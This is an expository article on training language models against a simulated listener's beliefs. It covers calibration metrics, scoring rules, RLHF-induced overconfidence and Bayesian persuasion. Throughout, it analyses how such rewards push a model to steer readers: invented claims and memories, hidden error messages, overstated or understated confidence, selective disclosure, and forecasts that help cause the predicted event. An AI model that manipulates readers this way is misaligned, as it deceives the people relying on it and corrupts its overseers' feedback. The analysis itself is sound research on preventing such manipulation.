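# Training language models on the beliefs they produce in a listener, and the incentive to manipulate that remains

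## Speaker confidence, listener belief and the pressure to steer

The wording of a language model's answer affects how far a reader trusts it. Listener-aware training adjusts the model, called the speaker, according to what a reader comes to believe. A second model, the listener, stands in for the reader. The trainer measures how likely the listener thinks the answer is to be correct, and rewards the speaker when that belief matches a checked fact. The two main methods are *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), in which the listener accepts or rejects answers to trivia questions, and *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which a reader forecasts the answers to questions after reading a longer text. Both were meant to stop models from leading people into confident mistakes. But both train a model on the effect its words have on someone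 else, and a model that gets good at this might also get good at manipulation.

A reader asks a model when a certain bridge opened. The model gives a year that it considers 70% likely to be right and writes "I'm fairly sure", and the reader comes away 90% sure. The speaker's credence is the model's 70%. The words are "I'm fairly sure" and anything else in the answer that makes it sound more or less certain. The induced belief is the reader's 90%. The truth is whether the bridge actually opened in that year.

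A model's credence may be a poor guide to the truth, and its words may misstate that credence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models state with the confidence in their internal probabilities. It describes stated confidence as a lossy channel, which can preserve some of the ranking among answers while getting the level of confidence wrong.

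The link between words and belief is also imprecise. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attached to 115 phrases in earlier psychological studies. "Fairly confident" averages 0.76, "reasonably certain" 0.80 and "sure" 0.83, so a reader who takes "fairly sure" to mean 90% is reading it high, but not strangely so. Models use some of these words differently from people. For instance, they often use "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people take it to mean.

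A reader can correctly interpret a phrase of uncertainty without adopting the probability it expresses. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to put numbers on sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and told them to estimate Sonia's confidence and set their own aside. In aggregate, the participants ordered the phrases consistently. But their answers don't show how likely they themselves would think rain was after reading the sentence. Induced belief here always means the reader's own belief about the event after reading.

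### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be right. Calibration can only be measured over many answers.

Calibration can apply to a model's words or to the reader's beliefs. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the words by having 15 models attach a percentage to each of 200 multiple-choice answers and checking the percentages against the answer key. Band and colleagues focused on the reader's beliefs. They call a model linguistically calibrated, with respect to a particular reader, if its texts let that reader make calibrated forecasts. The same text can therefore be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

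Suppose the bridge exchange happens a thousand times with different questions, and the model is right 700 times. Its 70% credence is then calibrated, and if it had written "70%", its words would have been calibrated too. But the reader, who is 90% confident each time, is wrong 300 times when she expects to be wrong 100 times. In the table by Duan and colleagues, the phrase nearest to 70% is "rather likely", at 0.69, so it would be a good choice for a speaker that wanted to leave an average reader 70% confident.

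The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a reader gives five answers a 90% chance of being right, and three of them are right. She gives another five a 60% chance, and two of them are right. The gaps are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.25. The result depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out. Researchers choose bins differently, so ECE figures from different papers are not exactly comparable.

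AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The ten answers make 25 such pairs. The right answer gets more confidence in nine pairs, the two tie in twelve, and the wrong answer gets more in four. Counting each tie as half gives 15/25, or 0.6.

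A forecaster can be good at ranking outcomes by likelihood but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and then put a probability on each. The probabilities were far too high, but the model tended to give higher ones to the conjectures it went on to settle.

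Training needs a score for each single forecast, and this is where proper scoring rules come in. A scoring rule $R(\hat p, y)$ rewards a forecast $\hat p$ once the outcome $y$ is known. It is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability $p$ can never expect more from announcing something else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(p,y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(\hat p,y)]$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by announcing the true probability. The log score and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better.

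For the bridge, with a true chance of 0.7, a forecast of 70% has an expected log score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69 of a reader who learned nothing and stayed at 50%, because the log score penalizes confident errors heavily. Some other plausible-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the score were simply the probability placed on the actual outcome, its expected value would be 0.58 for an honest 70% and 0.70 for claimed certainty.

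The three measures can rank readers differently. The table shows three readers' beliefs about the same ten answers. ECE is calculated with ten equal bins.

| Reader's beliefs | ECE | AUROC | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (three right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.87 |
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 99% on the right answers, 95% on the wrong ones | 0.47 | 1.00 | −1.50 |

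The second reader is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to trust, while the third always distinguishes trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones but would still act on all of them.

### Training on human preferences

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score, to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

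Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for that last stage. It raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to a better reward than usual, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, combined PPO with a KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward at each token for drifting from the starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and without a restraint like this the model can learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons.

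Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out, it trains the language model straight from pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

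The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one. The comparison with the frozen copy takes the place of the KL penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and β sets the penalty's strength. PPO's reward and DPO's preferences don't have to come from people's likes and dislikes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their DPO pairs from a listener's decisions and an answer key.

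Ordinary preference training seems to have made models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the developers' post-training, which includes more than RLHF. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points, and by 15.8 when the researchers also put the questions in the usual chat format.

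Reward models are part of the cause. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score to one copy of each answer and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the original dataset marked the answer as the worse one. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also cites work in which plain statements received higher rewards than emphatic ones, and hedged statements received negative rewards.

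*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives another reason why models become overconfident, one that applies even if nobody prefers confident answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, moves its probabilities towards the frequencies in the examples. Reinforcement learning shifts probability to the answers that earn more reward, so over many updates even a small advantage leaves one answer with nearly all the probability.

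The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, plain PPO raised a Llama model's expected calibration error on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it on a set of science questions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites an earlier finding that the percentages models state became better calibrated after RLHF, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in their six models. Recent models also differ. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat underconfident. This kind of training tends to make models overconfident, but developers can evidently counteract that.

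### Why researchers turned to the listener

The obvious remedy is to reward the speaker for stating its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies rewards of this type that encourage both accuracy and calibration, such as a fixed reward for a correct answer combined with a Brier score. Rewarding calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives wrong answers and assigns them 0% confidence is well calibrated but useless.

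A stated percentage is only one of several confidence cues. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models also suggest certainty through an authoritative tone, added detail and invented backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. A reward on the stated percentage does not cover these other cues, so a model could write "60%" in a paragraph that leaves its reader 90% confident.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much such cues affect people. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the default explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations failed to convey most of the information in those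 probabilities. In a second experiment, which varied the length of the explanations, longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

If any feature of a text can influence a listener, it makes sense to measure the listener's response, but developers must still choose what to reward. An approval reward depends on whether the listener likes or accepts the answer, regardless of whether it is true. If that reward grows with the listener's confidence, the speaker in the bridge exchange earns more when the listener ends at 90% than at 70%, and the most at 100%. An outcome-anchored reward compares the listener's belief or decision with a verified answer. If the reward is the log score and the true chance is 70%, the speaker's expected reward is highest when the listener ends at exactly 70%, so overselling reduces it.

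Here, steering means choosing words for their effect on the listener's belief rather than for the evidence they convey. Suppose a model says it is "fairly sure" that a bridge opened in a certain year, and a wary reader stays at 50%. The model could add that two sources give this year and a third gives another, or it could claim to remember the opening ceremony. If either reply would move the reader to 70%, the log score is the same for both, but the second is steering because the memory is made up and is no evidence about the bridge. Tone is harder to classify. An authoritative tone gives no reason to believe the answer, but if the model uses it only when it is probably right, it does inform a reader who has learned the pattern. The definition also leaves open whether steering someone towards a true belief is manipulation, which philosophers dispute.

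Rewarding a speaker for approval gives it a reason to steer the listener. It is still unclear whether checking the listener's belief against the truth removes that reason entirely or removes only the incentive to produce false and inflated beliefs.

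## Theory of what a reward on the listener's belief pays for

Once the speaker has chosen an answer, its chance $p$ of being right is fixed, and the speaker can vary only the wording, which affects the listener's belief $b$. A reward encourages the speaker to produce whichever $b$ earns the most on average for a given $p$. That value differs between approval, the log score and a payoff that depends on whether the listener accepts the answer. The calculations below are illustrations with invented speakers and listeners, except where they come from a named study.

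Any single answer is either right or wrong, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain about it. Here $p$ is the share of right answers among those that the speaker cannot tell apart, and the speaker's credence is assumed to equal that share. If the speaker were instead 80% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, a reward based on outcomes would favor leaving the listener at 60%, because it depends on how accurate the listener's belief is and not on whether the speaker shares it.

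### Approval

The simplest approval reward is $b$ itself. It is highest when the listener is certain, whatever $p$ is.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on almost exactly this reward. A model playing the prosecutor in a historical trial was rewarded for how much it raised a simulated juror's belief in conviction, with a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror's belief started at 10%, the model invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after.

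In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed a more general case, in which human evaluators see only part of what a model does. They showed that RLHF then favors whatever the evaluators believe to be best. In their example, an assistant installing software hides an error message, and the user, seeing no error, prefers that run to an honest one. If training on such feedback produces a model that is worse than the best possible one, that model must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. They found an exception, which they call unrealistic, in which apparent and real performance would agree on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly.

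### The log score

Under the log score, the speaker's expected reward is

$$S(b) = p\ln b + (1-p)\ln(1-b)$$

The expected reward has slope $p/b - (1-p)/(1-b)$ in the listener's belief $b$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The slope is positive when $b$ is below $p$ and negative when $b$ is above it, so the expected reward is highest at $b = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the speaker's expected reward is about −0.67 when the listener's belief is 60% and about −0.98 when it is 90%. Understating confidence also lowers the expected reward, but a belief of 50% only lowers it to about −0.69.

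This calculation holds the answer fixed, but a speaker can also choose which answer to give. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has a best expected score of −0.67, while a deliberately wrong answer that the listener does not believe at all gets a perfect 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that models can learn to exploit this. Small models trained on the log score or the Brier score alone ended up with accuracy near zero. Those rewards scored the model's stated confidence rather than a listener's belief, but the arithmetic is the same.

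Adding one point for a right answer does not fully solve the problem with the log score. At $p = 0.6$ the expected total is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is still below the 0 available for a deliberate error. Trying to answer correctly pays only when $p$ is above about 0.65. With the Brier score as the penalty, the expected total for a listener at $b = p$ is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is never negative and rises with $p$, so the speaker does best by giving its most likely answer and conveying the right confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that the same result holds for bounded proper scores in general, provided the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. The log score is unbounded, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every value of $p$.

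Band and colleagues avoid this problem differently. Their reader assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer. A text that only rules out an absurd year for the bridge earns a low reward, because the reader still assigns a low probability to the true year.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Suppose that the listener makes a decision instead of reporting a probability. The speaker earns +1 if the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, −1 if the listener accepts a wrong answer, and −0.5 if the listener rejects a right one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed this points scheme to the people in their human study, while their training used only a ranking of the four outcomes. The expected payoffs are

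$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)=2p-1 \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-0.5p = 1-1.5p$$

The two are equal at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.571. Above that point the speaker gains if the listener accepts.

At $p = 0.6$, the speaker gets 0.2 if the listener accepts and 0.1 if she rejects. Once she accepts, the speaker gets 0.2 whether she is 60% or 95% confident, so it gains nothing by conveying the difference. That matters if she later relies on the same belief for a decision with higher stakes. For example, a person who would accept an answer in a pub quiz at 60% confidence might want 90% before printing it in a guidebook.

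Problems also arise if the listener's cut-off is not 4/7. If she accepts only answers she thinks are more than 66% likely to be right, an honest speaker at 60% is rejected and gets a reward of 0.1. It would get 0.2 if it overstated its confidence enough to push her to 67%. A speaker can also gain by understating its confidence if the listener accepts anything above 50%, the cut-off Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their annotators. At $p = 0.55$, the reward is 0.1 for acceptance and 0.175 for rejection, so the speaker does better if it sounds unsure enough to be rejected.

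The table shows the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Listener's belief | Approval | Log score | Accepts above 4/7 | Accepts above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.98 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | −1.23 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the listener's cut-off is exactly 4/7, this payoff is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, so honesty never earns less than exaggeration but often earns the same. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, explains why this happens whenever a score comes from a limited set of decisions. Each decision contributes a straight segment to the plot of the best achievable payoff against $p$, and all reports on the same segment earn the same. A score is strictly proper only if this plot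 has no straight segments, as with the log score.

A speaker that does not know the listener's cut-off has a reason to exaggerate even more. Suppose that the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that a listener with belief $b$ accepts with probability $b$. At $p = 0.6$ the expected payoff is

$$0.2b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.1b$$

This keeps rising until the listener is certain. When $p$ is above 4/7, the speaker does best by sounding completely sure, and when $p$ is below 4/7, it does best by sounding as doubtful as possible. Training against varied listeners could therefore make a speaker's tone more extreme if the payoffs stay fixed.

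The remedy is to vary the payoffs along with the cut-off. Suppose rejecting an answer earns nothing, accepting a right answer earns 1, and accepting a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the listener's cut-off. Accepting then breaks even when $p = t$. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that averaging these payoffs over all cut-offs gives a strictly proper score, provided every cut-off has some weight. If the weights are $2(1-t)$, so that low cut-offs are more common than high ones, a right answer earns $1-(1-b)^2$ on average and a wrong one earns $-b^2$, which equals one point for correctness combined with the Brier penalty. An accept-or-reject listener can therefore teach a speaker to convey exact probabilities, but only if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer changes with the listener's cut-off.

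### A reader who discounts what the speaker writes

So far the speaker has been able to produce any belief in the listener, and the wording has not mattered. But the log score rewards an accurate belief, and the speaker may have to write something false to produce one.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets out several mathematical models of how people depart from ideal reasoning. In one, called affine distortion, the reader's final belief is a weighted average of a reference belief and the belief that the evidence supports. If the reference is the reader's starting belief, she moves toward the belief that the evidence supports, but not far enough.

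Take a reader who starts at 50% and moves only half as far as the speaker's stated figure $s$ would justify. Her belief is

$$b = 0.5 + 0.5(s-0.5) = 0.25 + 0.5s$$

A speaker has an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and its listener discounts the confidence it states. If the speaker writes "70%", the listener ends up at 60% and the expected log score is −0.632. If it writes "90%", she ends up at 70% and the expected score is −0.611, the best possible. Rewarding the speaker for the accuracy of her belief therefore favors the false statement of 90%.

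The best figure to write is $2p - 0.5$, which reaches 100% when $p$ is 0.75, so this speaker would claim certainty for any answer more than 75% likely to be right. If the reader overreacts, the speaker would understate its confidence instead. Cheng and colleagues describe a model by the economist David Grether in which people can give new evidence too much weight. If a reader starts at 50% and squares the odds that the evidence supports, the best way to leave her at 70% is to write "60%".

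Whether this adjustment is dishonest depends partly on the words. A phrase such as "fairly sure" has no exact meaning beyond how people understand it, so a speaker that chooses phrases by their usual effect on readers is just communicating well. But "90%" literally means that answers marked that way should be right nine times in ten. The log score depends on the text only through $b$, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made this kind of adjustment for real people and accepted that it could mislead them. People's final answers improved when the displayed confidence was too high.

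### When the assumptions fail

The log score reliably favors accurate beliefs in real readers only under certain assumptions:

- The simulated listener responds to the text as the real reader would.
- The trainer has a checked answer to every question that matters to the reader.
- Nothing else in the speaker's reward depends on what the listener believes.
- The listener's belief does not change the answer.

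Even when all of these conditions hold, a speaker may be able to steer a calibrated listener by choosing what to reveal, a central topic in Bayesian persuasion.

In this example, training on a reader who is more skeptical than the real one does much more harm than training on one who is more trusting. Suppose that training uses the reader who moves only halfway, but the real reader takes figures literally. The speaker writes "90%" for its 70% answer and she believes it, which leaves her worse off than if she had learned nothing (−0.76 against −0.69). If training instead uses the literal reader and the real one moves only halfway, she ends up at 60% and scores −0.63, a small loss.

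A mistaken model of the reader does not always hurt her, though. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies senders with aims of their own and finds that a sender who misjudges the receiver's bias can leave her either better or worse off.

Training with a mix of readers doesn't solve the problem either. If half the readers take figures literally and half move only halfway from 50% to the stated figure, the speaker's best single figure for an answer that is 70% likely to be right is about 73%. The literal readers end up at 73% and the others at 62%, so neither group is calibrated.

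Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader to imitate a larger language model, which stood in for human readers. They used a KL penalty to stop the speaker from exploiting the surrogate's mistakes. The surrogate's probabilities for different answers also need not add up to 100%, so a text might lead it to put 80% on each of two incompatible answers and earn a high log score whichever was right. They therefore penalized totals that differed from 100% and proved that a large enough penalty makes the score strictly proper again.

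**Another reward.** Suppose that the speaker earns the log score plus a bonus of $\lambda b$ for the listener's approval. The expected reward is highest where

$$b - p = \lambda\, b(1-b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this simplifies to $b = \sqrt{p}$. A speaker who is 70% confident in an answer would then aim to make the listener 84% confident in it, and a speaker who is 25% confident would aim for 50%. The log score limits this exaggeration but doesn't remove it. A developer who added a listener-based reward to ordinary preference training could get this result, since reward models tend to favor confident answers.

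Boutilier studied the same problem in human experts. His example is a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he gains by exaggerating the chance of rain. The mayor can get him to report honestly with a payment that offsets this interest, but only if she knows how large it is. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit his misreporting but generally can't eliminate it. A reward for correctness alone doesn't create this conflict, because it doesn't depend on what the listener believes.

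**Unchecked questions.** Scoring the reader's belief about the bridge's opening year gives the speaker no direct reason to be accurate about who designed it. Band and colleagues checked one question per paragraph, so most claims could go unchecked. If the speaker can't predict which claim the trainer will check, the log score still favors accuracy on all of them, but a competing reward can easily outweigh a rare check. Suppose each claim earns an approval bonus of $0.1b$ and has a one in ten chance of being checked. The bonus then matters as much as the expected log score, so $\lambda$ is effectively 1 and the speaker again aims for $\sqrt{p}$. If the trainer never checks a claim, the approval bonus is the only reward for it.

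The same goes for claims that trainers would not usually think to check, such as the invented memory of the opening ceremony.

**Beliefs that change the outcome.** *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. The assumption holds when the question is what year a bridge opened, but it may not hold when the question is whether a bank will fail, because people's beliefs about the bank can affect whether it does.

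*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the paper's response curve, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate. Applying the log score to that curve gives a best forecast of about 97%, which leads to a run with a probability of about 94%. Its expected score is −0.25, compared with −0.33 for an accurate forecast of 10%. The forecaster scores higher by helping to cause the run, because near-certain events are easier to predict, and it also exaggerates the chance of a run.

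Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every strictly proper score. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster has limited influence, they designed scores that bring the best forecast as close to accuracy as one likes. They showed that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022) likewise found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposed a simple class of scores that avoids this in his model. Training on trivia removes this incentive because the speaker can't change an answer already in the answer key.

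## Theory of how a calibrated listener can still be steered

A speaker can steer a listener while leaving all of the listener's beliefs calibrated. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. A sender decides what evidence a receiver will see, and the receiver draws the correct conclusion from it and then acts. The best-known example, involving a prosecutor and a judge, comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

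### The prosecutor and the judge

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and she convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

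Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate investigation. His best choice incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and clears the rest. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts all 60.

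| Investigation | Judge's beliefs about 100 defendants | Convicted | Right verdicts | ECE | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% for all | 0 | 70 | 0 | −0.611 |
| The prosecutor's | 0% for 40, 50% for 60 | 60 | 70 | 0 | −0.416 |
| Full disclosure | 0% for 70, 100% for 30 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The judge is calibrated in all three cases. Under the prosecutor's scheme, the defendants she is certain are innocent all are, and exactly half of those she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty. Yet her verdicts are right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. Still, evidence can't lower the expected payoff of a receiver who reasons correctly, because she can always ignore it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves the same for receivers with the kind of bias it studies.

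A language model could do the same thing with its wording. Suppose a model gives right answers 30% of the time and can distinguish them from its wrong ones, and its listener accepts any answer she thinks is at least 50% likely to be right. The model could write "it's a toss-up" on every right answer and on an equal number of wrong ones, and label the rest as wrong. She would then accept 60% of its answers. Half of the "toss-up" answers would be right, so the phrase would be accurate as a frequency, but the model would have grouped right and wrong answers together because she accepts answers at 50%.

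Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a rational listener's beliefs must average out to her starting belief, and that a sender can produce any set of beliefs with that average by choosing the right investigation. Here the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A sender rewarded in direct proportion to a calibrated listener's belief therefore gains nothing from steering, because her average belief is 30% whatever he does. He gains when her action jumps at some level of belief, as a decision to convict or accept does.

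To find the sender's best scheme, they plot his payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of this curve at her starting belief is the most he can get on average. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between beliefs of 0% and 50%. At a starting belief of 30%, its height is 0.6. In general, full disclosure is best for the sender if his payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, and silence is best if it is concave. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which bases a benchmark for language models on this theory, notes that the best scheme is often carefully designed partial disclosure.

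A more demanding listener leaves less room for steering. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could add just one innocent person for every nine guilty ones and would get 33 convictions instead of 60.

The example works only if the prosecutor can't hide or alter the result. A deployed model is in a roughly similar position if its behavior is stable, because a listener with enough experience can learn how often its "toss-up" answers are right. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, argue that calibration can substitute for this kind of commitment. The listener doesn't need to know how the speaker produces its forecasts, as long as they are reliable when taken at face value.

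### Calibration and informativeness

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated but differ greatly in how much they tell the listener. In an example from Feng and Tang, half of all cases have a 30% chance of an outcome and the other half have a 90% chance. A forecaster who always says 60% is calibrated, and so is one who says 30% or 90% to match each case. The first has an expected log score of −0.67, and the second has one of −0.47.

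The Brier score shows where the difference comes from. Take all the cases in which the listener's belief is $b$, and let $q$ be the share in which the event happens. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* sets out, her expected penalty is

$$(b-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even if her belief is accurate. ECE measures only miscalibration, so it is zero for all three investigations. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.21 with no investigation, 0.15 under the prosecutor's scheme and 0 under full disclosure. The log score splits in the same way. A speaker rewarded only with a proper score therefore does best to reveal everything it knows about the question.

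The score gives the speaker a reason to disclose, but a trainer can't tell from the score alone whether the speaker has done so. An honest investigator whose only test incriminated 3/7 of innocent people would also score −0.416. To detect withholding, the trainer would need to know what the speaker knew.

In making the case for linguistic calibration, Band and colleagues point out that a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate how well a decision will turn out, and that acting on those forecasts is then her best strategy. This is also true of the judge, who can't improve on her verdicts given what the prosecutor shows her, but could improve on them greatly with better evidence. Band and colleagues train on the log score, which does reward better evidence, but a developer who only checked that readers were calibrated would miss the problem.

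A second reward can make withholding worthwhile again. Suppose that the prosecutor earns one point per conviction plus $w$ times the log score of the judge's belief. His average payoffs are

$$\text{his scheme: } 0.6 - 0.416w \qquad\qquad \text{full disclosure: } 0.3$$

The prosecutor's scheme beats complete openness if $w$ is below about 0.72. At $w = 0.5$, its payoff is 0.39. No intermediate scheme beats both, because his total payoff is convex on each side of the judge's cut-off. As $w$ rises, he therefore switches abruptly from the scheme with 60 convictions to complete openness. If the Brier penalty replaces the log score, he switches only at $w = 2$. If the judge convicts only at 90%, a log-score weight of about 0.31 is enough to make him switch.

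In the previous section, the competing reward pushed the listener's belief above the truth, so checking her calibration could have exposed the effect. Here she is perfectly calibrated on both sides of the switch. A developer who combined an outcome-anchored reward with a reward for sales or accepted answers could create this incentive, and the ECE would not show it.

### Persuasion with a limited calibration error

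Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so a developer has to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang ask how a self-interested forecaster, whom they call the principal, would best use a fixed allowance of ECE. In their model, the listener takes each forecast at face value as long as the total error stays within the allowance.

With the prosecutor's numbers, an allowance of $\varepsilon$ raises the share of convictions to $0.6 + 2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, he can attach a 50% forecast to 70 of 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. The judge convicts all 70, and 60 of her 100 verdicts are correct, fewer than if she had heard nothing. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ she convicts everyone.

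Feng and Tang derive the best general strategy for a principal whose payoff depends only on the forecast. The principal sets high forecasts above the true frequency and low forecasts below it, and keeps those in between exactly calibrated. Any of these three ranges can be empty. The prosecutor only inflates forecasts at the top, because he gains nothing by making the judge surer of an acquittal. The principal puts error where it gives him the most influence, and at the optimum one more unit of error adds the same gain at every forecast he distorts.

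They suggest this could explain why neural networks are often overconfident at one end of the scale and underconfident at the other, if the training loss plays the role of the principal's payoff. The resemblance is weak evidence for this explanation, since Xie and colleagues explain overconfidence after reinforcement learning without appealing to persuasion.

A larger allowance doesn't always hurt the listener. Feng and Tang construct a case in which her expected payoff is 0 under perfect calibration but about 2.2 when the allowance is 0.05. Being able to mislead her more about some cases makes the principal willing to tell her when another outcome is certain, which he previously concealed. If the allowance rises just above 0.05, however, her expected loss becomes unlimited.

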